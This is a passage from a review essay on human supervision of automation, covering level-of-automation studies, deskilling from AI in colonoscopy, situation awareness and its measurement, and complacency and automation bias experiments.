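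However, the figure of −.90 does not come from all six experiments, because only two have a value for return to manual control in the published table of individual results: Manzey and colleagues (2012), at −.82, and Reichenbach and colleagues (2011), at −1. Their mean is −.91, close to the published figure. A table in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, also has no value for two of the other four experiments, and the overall average of −.34 can be reproduced only if the remaining two contributed nothing either.

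The same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both experiments, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The two experiments also have a large influence on the general result, since the average for return to manual control across the other seven is only about −.17. Their results on the mechanism differ too. Situation awareness fell with more automation in the 2012 experiment but did not change in the 2011 one.

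It is still plausible that automation does particular harm when the machine makes the choice, and the two experiments support this. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at their data, and two experiments from one team are not enough to show that harm generally jumps at that point. On this evidence, a hospital might reasonably keep nurses choosing treatments if that sacrificed little, but it would need better evidence before giving up a large benefit in routine care.

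### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in these experiments were students. The nuclear simulator study in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) matters in the dispute because it tested for the same trade-off among licensed crews. The crews followed operating procedures either by hand or with a computer system that automated the steps to one of three degrees.

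In each scenario the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. The stuck valve caused trouble again, once during another disturbance and once after the reactor shut down automatically. A crew that forgot about the block valve or was slow to close it risked losing coolant.

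More automation did not affect how well the crews handled these failures or reduce their workload, but situation awareness rose with automation. Only the operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect, because they reported that it was harder to stay involved when the system did more.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. Their main objection was that the valve had failed while the procedure system was still working correctly, and a good aid might well help a crew to manage such a fault. They also pointed out that the experiment had not measured routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and during failures. With only eight crews, it might have missed a real effect. And they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had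 dismissed the operators' opinions too easily.

The dispute about situation awareness is over how it was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important different plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with plant experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, added that the crew may have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, so the ratings could miss earlier confusion.

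Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve was a recurring problem the crews had to keep in mind throughout. They also objected, with some justification, that the critics were demanding a stricter measure than the meta-analysis had used. To address the criticism about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect, but automation still made no significant difference to response time or task performance.

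An earlier experiment in the same research programme provides some of the missing evidence on routine work. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, the experiment was small, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the system.

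The nuclear experiments give good reason to doubt that more automation always harms a trained crew's response to a plant fault. They provide much less evidence about how a crew would respond to a faulty procedure system. A crew that receives a wrong instruction must first notice the error, and these crews never faced that problem.

Endsley defended the lumberjack effect by arguing that more automation makes these failures of awareness more likely, while other conditions, such as competing tasks and poor displays, also affect their probability. On this view, a few experiments that didn't find the effect would not refute it. She also cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she classed as problems of awareness in pilots who were out of the loop. These cases show that experienced operators have this problem outside the laboratory, but they can't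 show that it becomes more common with more automation, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident.

### What counts as an automation failure?

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as an automation failure. Wickens and colleagues did not count the stuck valve as one. Endsley accepted most of their other objections but disagreed on this point, because many real automation problems begin with something breaking elsewhere in the system.

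Skraaning and Jamieson later proposed a classification of automation failures, hoping that researchers would test more kinds in experiments. Elementary failures include power loss and programming errors. Systemic failures arise when the automation meets conditions its designers did not plan for, acts on bad sensor data, or hides a broken component by compensating for it. In interaction breakdowns, the operator may not know which mode the machine is in. The classification lists human and organisational mistakes separately, including those caused by poor training.

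The *Royal Majesty* case shows why a broad definition is useful. An engineer could truthfully say that the ship's GPS receiver and autopilot both worked as designed. But the officers needed the ship to be in the right place, and which component was at fault made no difference to them.

Fifteen commentaries on the proposal appeared in 2024. Endsley thought the proposal mixed causes with effects and put too much blame on operators. She also asked for evidence that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that this evidence did not yet exist and said they were running experiments to look for it. Until they have results, the classification is useful for planning experiments but doesn't predict how an operator will perform.

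Past experiments have been narrow. In a review of 164 studies of automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez found only two that used a systemic failure. Another commentator, Loft, pointed out that experimenters usually make the machine fail at random a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. At work, a machine's reliability often depends on the situation, so an experienced operator may learn which situations call for closer attention. If so, laboratory experiments may overstate the harm from failures that operators can anticipate. They may also understate the harm from failures like the one on the *Royal Majesty*, which gave the officers no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

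### Railway signallers in a disruption

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested professionals with a system they used every day. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked the same half-hour of timetable in a simulator at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every train's route themselves. At the middle level, the system repeatedly set fixed routes that they had chosen. At the highest level, it used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station.

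The signallers scored an average of 75% against the timetable by hand, 82% with fixed routes and 85% with full route-setting. The difference between the two automated conditions was not statistically significant. Fixed routes therefore gave much of the benefit while still letting the signaller choose where trains went. That would be a good compromise if leaving this choice to the machine does turn out to have especially serious drawbacks.

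The signallers also rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. With full automation, the average rose from 1.8 before the closure to 3.7 after it, the largest increase of the three conditions. It was still lower than with fixed routes, where it rose from 3.3 to 4.4, or by hand, where it rose from 4.4 to 5.5. With full automation, signallers spent about six minutes out of every 15 sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked by hand. When the platform closed, they had to step in quickly and block routes to it.

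The steep rise looks like the result of operators being pulled back into the work, as the lumberjack effect would predict, but the signallers' performance does not seem to have suffered. The evidence is limited because each signaller got a single score for the whole half-hour, which combined the disruption with the quiet period before it. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. The route-setting system had not broken down, but its rules could not be relied on to cope with a closed platform, which comes close to a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's classification. Wickens and colleagues would probably count it as a failure only if the system had set a wrong route.

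### Losing a skill through lack of practice

An operator who has lost track of a process may recover within minutes by looking at the right displays, but that won't bring back a forgotten skill. Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade when a machine took away the chance to practise them. Short experiments are badly suited to testing this, because a student who learns a task in the morning and loses the machine's help in the afternoon hasn't had time to forget much.

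The loss of skill should also be selective. An airline pilot who flies take-offs by hand and leaves the cruise to the autopilot keeps practising take-offs, but gets less practice at working out the aircraft's position or planning the next part of the route. Total flying hours would not show this difference. To find out which skills a pilot has lost, an examiner would have to test the tasks that the automation usually does.

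Recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the software after they had become used to it.

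The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. Afterwards, the software was on or off depending on the date. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without the software (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

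This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The patients in the later period were somewhat younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the association remained. A harder problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

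With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In earlier randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had only lost some skill at working alone, one would expect them to do at least as well with the software as they had before it arrived, which suggests that something else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing AI with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse. That could explain part of the pattern, but so could a change in the patients or in the pace of work.

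Lack of practice also doesn't explain the Polish result well. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the software was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected computer support. If they are right, the doctors' ability may be intact, and extra practice might help less than a way of keeping them alert.

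*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of skill loss other than the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested for skill loss with a better design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that tracks adenoma detection but doesn't need a laboratory result.

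The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was taken away. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller loss remains possible. The two studies also used different software and counted detections differently. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely in the last phase, while the Polish doctors continued to use it on some days and not others, which may have encouraged them to rely on it.

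Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was no established remedy for deskilling. The present evidence gives doctors reason to check their detection rates without AI occasionally, but a hospital that stopped using AI for fear of skill loss would be acting on one uncertain result.

For less experienced doctors, it matters as much whether they learn from the machine. The seven in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the rate was 36.3% after the AI was removed. After allowing for differences between the doctors, they found no significant change from the rate before AI. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the AI was removed, so the result is imprecise.

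Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*: doctors who had AI during their initial training performed better colonoscopies later. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference. But when doctors start using AI may also matter, because the Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and may already have formed their habits of looking.

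## Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

A doctor who has kept her skill at finding polyps can switch immediately to working without the software, because what she needs is in the picture in front of her. A pilot or plant operator who takes over in the middle of a process needs situation awareness as well as skill. An operator with too little situation awareness is out of the loop, and may be slow to notice a failure or to take over even if his skills are intact.

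### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 and later built a model around it. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats it as something a person needs before making a decision. It has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. What matters depends on the job. For a pilot, the items listed in slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, include other aircraft, terrain, the assigned runway, and the points at which to climb or descend.

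Suppose an air traffic controller has two airliners on crossing tracks. One is flying level at 10,000 feet. She told the other to climb only to 7,000 feet, but its crew misheard her. Its radar label now shows 7,300 feet, and the altitude is rising by 1,500 feet a minute. In just under two minutes the plane will reach 10,000 feet, at about the point where the tracks cross.

If she is busy with traffic elsewhere on the screen and never sees the reading, she has failed at perception. If she sees 7,300 but does not connect it with her own instruction, perhaps because she thinks she cleared this flight to 12,000 feet, she has failed at comprehension. If she realises that the aircraft has climbed past its limit but does not work out where it will be in two minutes, and so answers another call first, she has failed at projection. A flashing label would help with the first failure but might do nothing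 for a controller who has already read the number and misunderstood it.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes two crashes that involved failures at the first two levels of situation awareness. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. At Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots chose the wrong units for their descent, so the aircraft came down far more steeply than they intended. The display showed the number, but the unit appeared only on the selection button.

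In Endsley's model, the main limits on awareness are attention and working memory. The controller's goals help by directing her attention to aircraft that might conflict, although a sudden alarm can pull it away. Her mental model of how aircraft behave helps even more. An experienced controller recognises "climbing traffic under crossing traffic" as a familiar pattern, so she knows its meaning and likely outcome without having to work them out from the separate numbers.

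The same shortcut can mislead a controller who expects the climbing aircraft to level off. She may glance at its label, see roughly what she expected and move on. What a person sees shapes her awareness, which then guides where she looks next. An early mistake can therefore persist, as it did for more than a day among the officers of the Royal Majesty.

### How automation takes awareness away

People using automation look at the raw data less often than people doing the task by hand, according to several eye-tracking studies cited by Gouraud and colleagues. This can be a sensible use of limited attention, but operators who look less often have older information when something changes, and their minds may also wander from the task.

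An operator who watches the displays may still not understand the situation. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, contrast a person who plans, chooses and acts with a passive processor of information, who watches what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. The passive processor scans the same displays but doesn't have to form a plan, so he has less reason to work out how the readings fit together. In one study that Gouraud and colleagues review, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, passive controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly and recalled less of it as it grew heavier.

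Automation can also remove or hide feedback. A person steering by hand feels the controls grow heavier or notices that he is correcting more and more to one side. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem had become. When it stopped compensating, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automation could hide trends in this way. Power plant operators told one researcher that they generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing".

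These causes call for different remedies. A designer can restore a missing signal fairly easily, and a better display may get the operator to look at the raw data again. Passive processing is harder to fix, because an operator can have every reading in view without thinking about any of them.

### The Endsley and Kiris experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tried to find out whether lost awareness really goes with slow recovery, and which of these causes was responsible. Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. The experiment compared five levels of control:

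- The participant decided without help.
- The system recommended a route and the participant chose.
- The system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
- The system acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They also had lower situation awareness, though this loss was smaller at intermediate levels of control. This experiment led to the suggestion that medium automation is best.

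Participants using automation could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. The results support this conclusion, because people who had stopped looking should have missed the facts as well. But it is still an inference from a short laboratory task, and slower decisions in people with lower awareness could have other causes, such as being out of practice at choosing routes.

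In a later experiment with less clear-cut results, Kaber and Endsley had 30 students play a game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes of different sizes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so players needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which differed in how they divided four tasks between the player and the computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two trials, control returned to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters stopped the game three times to ask the student about the situation.

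In normal play, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out their choices. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies together. The fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), also reports that students recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they had higher situation awareness and lower workload when the computer had been selecting the options.

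This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, since choosing should keep a person thinking. It also conflicts with the suggestion from the meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues that the greatest danger begins when a machine selects actions. One explanation is that the game was so fast that students had time to look around only when they didn't have to choose. In the navigation task, by contrast, choosing was most of the work. If this is right, automation lowers awareness when it removes the reason to think about a situation, but may raise it when the operator would otherwise be too busy to think. The nuclear crews whose awareness improved with automated procedures may be another example.

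### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) generalises from several decades of such research to what she calls the automation conundrum. The more autonomy designers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust it becomes, the less aware its operators will be and the less likely they are to take over successfully when needed. The idea is close to Bainbridge's ironies, but Endsley makes reduced awareness the main explanation for why people supervise better machines less well.

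Given the conundrum, a better machine can be either safer or more dangerous, depending on how often it fails and how often the operator corrects the failure. If a machine fails F times a year and the operator corrects a share r of those failures, then F × (1 − r) failures go uncorrected. The example below compares three versions of a machine, using invented figures.

| Version | Failures a year | Share rescued | Uncorrected failures |
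|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Somewhat more reliable | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| Much more reliable | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The second version is the worst of the three because, although it fails half as often as the original, the operator misses three times as large a share of the failures. The third version has the best record even though its operator is the least capable supervisor. So the conundrum is worst for machines that are reliable enough to make the operator less vigilant but still fail fairly often. The calculation treats all failures as equally serious, though, and a machine that handles the easy problems may leave the operator with only the hard ones.

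In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley limits the claim by saying that the conundrum will undermine safety as long as a system needs human oversight and intervention to succeed.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe how an organisation can make the problem worse when rarely engaged operators intervene badly and managers respond by automating more. One example is the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has fired on friendly forces. The US Army acknowledged that its operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. It also found gaps in its training standards and unclear procedures for autonomous operation, so automation was not the only cause.

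Tsamados and colleagues expect the loss of awareness to become more urgent as AI systems take on more complex tasks. They also point out that systems based on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) often need regular instructions from the operator in ordinary language. Giving frequent instructions might keep the operator involved, but the number of instructions would be a poor measure of what an operator knows. A programmer, for example, can give a coding agent twenty instructions in a morning and read none of the code.

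### Three ways to measure awareness

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to stop the task and ask about the situation. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and questions the operator. An air traffic controller might have to give the altitude of each aircraft (perception), name any that has left its assigned altitude (comprehension) and say which pairs will come too close if nobody acts (projection). The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record, which gives a separate score for each level that doesn't depend on how well the controller was doing the job.

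SAGAT freezes the task, blanks the screen and asks operators about the situation, so critics object that it also tests memory. A controller who knows exactly where on the screen to find an altitude may not remember it, and she gets no credit for knowing where to look. Freezing the task is also impractical in real operations, and the questions may teach people what to look for next time.

Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on and the task running while an air traffic controller answers questions. The controller first signals that she is ready for a question. The delay before this signal measures her workload, and the time she then takes to answer correctly measures her awareness. She can answer quickly if she either remembers the information or knows where to find it on the display, so SPAM counts both as awareness.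 Its weakness is that answering questions adds to her work. A busy controller may put off a question until things calm down, so the method can miss the moments when awareness is worst. A question about two particular aircraft may also draw her attention to a conflict between them.

Self-rating is the cheapest method. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate the demands of the situation, the attention they had available and their understanding. The score is

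understanding − (demand − supply)

where supply means the available attention. Suppose the second officer of the Royal Majesty had rated each from 1 to 7 an hour before the grounding. On a quiet watch he might have given 6 for understanding, 2 for demand and 5 for supply. His score would be 6 − (2 − 5) = 9, out of a possible 13, while his ship was many miles off course. SART measures how well people think they are following the situation, which is worth knowing because it may decide whether they ask for help. But it can't detect an error that the person hasn't noticed. The formula also rewards an easy task, so if automation lightens the work the score can rise without any gain in knowledge. In a 1998 comparison by Endsley and colleagues, SART scores did not correlate with SAGAT scores but did go with people's confidence.

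It is less clear how well even the objective measures predict performance. Endsley's 2021 review of SAGAT and SPAM reported that both predict it strongly. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues objected that her analysis of the correlations included only statistically significant positive results. If a measure predicts performance in four of ten experiments, averaging only those four overstates how well it predicts. Bakdash and colleagues found a weaker average relationship when they analysed results without selecting them in this way.

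Endsley's justification was that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance. That is true, since a controller who forgets an airline's name can still keep two aircraft apart. But researchers have to decide which questions are relevant before they see the results. Until more of them do, SAGAT and SPAM are useful for showing what operators in an experiment knew and missed, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular operator will cope with a failure.

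### Does lost awareness explain anything?

The psychologist John Flach raised a more basic objection in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995). He warned that the concept can lead to circular reasoning, in which investigators infer from a crew's wrong response that the crew lost awareness, then use the loss of awareness to explain the response. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel took the criticism further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They called situation awareness a folk model, by which they meant an everyday label that seems to explain a problem but only renames it, fits almost any case and can't be proved wrong. Dekker had made a similar objection to the official account of the Royal Majesty grounding.

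Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that awareness differs from performance and that researchers can measure it separately, against the true state of the world. A pilot may not know what his autopilot is doing and still fly perfectly because nothing goes wrong, while another may understand an emergency completely and be unable to escape it. They also argued that the concept can be refuted, because it yields predictions about who will do badly and when, and that it helps designers choose a remedy, since an overloaded operator needs less to do but one who has lost track may need more.

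Both sides are right about different uses of the term. The reasoning is not circular when an experimenter freezes a simulation before a failure, scores operators' answers, and then finds that those with low scores recover more slowly. Endsley and Kiris's result is of this general kind, and it could have been different. The charge of circularity does hold against accident reports that infer lost awareness from the accident itself. It also weakens Endsley's count of aircraft accidents and the meta-analysis results based on scoring errors as lost awareness. Even a sound finding that comprehension was low only helps a designer decide where to look for a cause, without identifying it.

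### Awareness spread over people and devices

In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices, not to one person's mind. Each person or device holds part of the relevant information, and the system works if the right part gets where it is needed in time. They do not all need the same information. A pilot has to know her own aircraft's fuel state in detail, the controller needs to know only that she is short of fuel, and the radar holds positions that neither of them has memorised.

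To study a system in this way, researchers trace who passes what information to whom, usually from recordings and transcripts, and draw the result as a network. On the Royal Majesty, testing the second officer's knowledge would have shown only that he was wrong. A map of the exchanges would also have shown that neither the Loran-C position nor the GPS receiver's warning was reaching him, and that his false buoy report kept the master from finding out.

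Endsley replied that devices hold data but do not comprehend it, and that her model already covers teams by asking what each member needs to know. Her reply is most convincing for takeovers. If a coding agent logs every file it deletes, the information is in the system, but the programmer deciding whether to stop the agent can use it only if she has read the log and understood which deletions matter. Stanton's approach is better for finding where information got stuck. It is harder to use it to produce a score that researchers can compare with the truth, because the network shows that a message passed between two people but not whether the second one understood it.

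## Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

Operators stay aware of an automated process by checking it, but when the machine is reliable, they usually find nothing wrong. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers have often shown that people miss a machine's failures, but have found it harder to show that those people were checking too little.

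### Why people miss rare failures

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small equal steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing more double steps, although these were no harder to see. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes.

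People also miss signals that they don't expect, even at the start of a watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a target object in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, largely because they gave up searching sooner. Making a machine more reliable puts its operator in the same position, because each check becomes less likely to find a failure.

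Operators' minds may also wander. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 people to supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around groups of obstacles. On one day the autopilot chose a path that led to a collision at 27 of the 67 groups, and on another day at 5. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had just been. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten.

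People trusted the better autopilot more, but the frequency of unrelated thoughts didn't differ significantly between the two days. Gouraud and colleagues had expected minds to wander more with the better autopilot, but boredom and time seem to explain the wandering better than confidence in the machine. People whose minds had wandered rated the work as less demanding, had smaller pupils and blinked more. Participants still caught 87% to 92% of the autopilot's errors on average in both conditions. The orange circle that appeared around any obstacle the drone was about to hit probably helped, and participants had almost nothing else to do.

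### The complacency experiment

Most operators have other tasks besides monitoring the machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in total, on how competing tasks and the machine's pattern of errors affect monitoring. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same group, describes the method in detail for 24 participants.

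Each person did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervised a program that monitored four meters. In every ten-minute block the meters showed 16 malfunctions, most of which the program detected and corrected. When it missed one, its green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to press a key before the fault disappeared.

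For half the participants, the program was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 for the rest. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks in four sessions.

The two groups detected the program's failures about equally well in the first block. After that, the group whose program varied in reliability did significantly better in every block, and from the fifth block on it caught more than 80% of the failures. The detection rate of the group whose program had constant reliability stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off without warning. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

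It made no significant difference whether the constant program missed two malfunctions in every block or seven. Someone who has to step in seven times in ten minutes is often reminded that the machine can fail, so the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving in the same way. A machine that performs well in one block and poorly in the next prevents them from settling on such a view.

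The 1993 paper's other experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. People who had only the meters to supervise detected failures very efficiently, even when the automation's reliability was constant. So the low detection rates came from steady automation combined with other work that needed attention. Since it isn't sensible to make a machine erratic to keep its operator alert, a designer can instead reduce the operator's other work when checking matters most.

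It is less clear whether some people are more prone to complacency than others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman devised a questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automation to measure a person's potential for complacency. Lee and See report in *Trust in automation* that, when reliability was constant, high scorers detected just over half of the failures and low scorers less than a fifth. But in a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey write that the group found higher scores went with poorer detection, though only among the high scorers (a correlation of −.42). Employers would have no good reason to choose supervisors by such a questionnaire while reviews disagree about the direction of the effect.

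### How often should an operator look?

In *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. An ideal supervisor with several things to watch would check each one only as often as it warranted. That supervisor would rarely check a machine that almost never failed, and would therefore miss some of its failures.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a look costs the operator c, because it takes attention from other work, and each minute that a fault goes undiscovered costs k. Faults occur at a rate of λ per minute. If the operator looks every T minutes, a fault waits T/2 minutes on average before the next look. The average cost per minute is then

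c/T + λkT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λk)). Take c as 1 and k as 10. With a fault every 20 minutes, the best interval between looks is 2 minutes. With a fault every 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, it is 20 minutes. This operator leaves a typical fault undiscovered for 10 minutes and is still doing the job as well as possible. An investigator who knew only that the fault had gone unnoticed for 10 minutes might well call the operator complacent.

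In the meter experiment, each fault vanished after ten seconds. A person who glanced at the meters every 30 seconds would catch only a third of the faults, but the results do not show that the person should have looked more often. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks and had not said how much a missed malfunction mattered. Missing one also had no consequences that participants could learn from.

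The experiment still provides some evidence against the objection. Both groups faced the same average number of program failures, 4.5 per block, until the program was switched off. The variable-reliability group caught far more of them and did not do significantly worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. This suggests that the other group could have looked more often without doing much worse at those tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the groups were small and people have good reason to check a machine more often when its reliability keeps changing.

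A fair test therefore needs a standard for how often an operator should look, and researchers have to set it before they see the results. They also have to record each time the operator looks. Moray and Inagaki would call an operator complacent only for looking less often than the standard, and sceptical for looking more often. The standard is hard to calculate for a whole cockpit, where nobody has agreed values for c and k. It is easier to set when a machine gives specific advice, because an expert can list the readings needed to confirm it.

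### Following wrong advice

Automation bias refers to two kinds of mistake that people make with machines that advise or warn them. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation from the machine. The officers of the Royal Majesty made an error of omission when they assumed the ship's position was right because the position alarm was silent.

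*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured omission errors in a simulated flight task. All the students could see fully accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that warned them of most events needing a response. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. How much attention an operator gives the machine's work depends on the machine's features, the operator's attitudes and the load from other tasks. Each uneventful period encourages the operator to check less, as on the Royal Majesty, until they notice a failure and check more for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey found the same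 problems in experts and beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them.

Attention involves processing information as well as looking at it. In some experiments, people called up every reading they needed to reject a machine's wrong diagnosis but accepted the diagnosis anyway. A log of their actions would record these checks, but they had apparently not taken in what they saw. So a rule requiring operators to open certain screens before approving a recommendation would prevent only some errors of commission.

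*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already been trained to use AI critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the others.

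Automation bias explains only part of this difference. The doctors who saw only sound recommendations may have scored higher because the advice helped them, so a doctor who caught and rejected every planted error might still have scored lower than they did. A third group working without AI would have separated the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. The trial does show that bad advice misled these doctors despite their training in AI.

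### Training with deliberate machine errors

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, compared training that warns people a machine can fail with training that lets them see it fail. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong.

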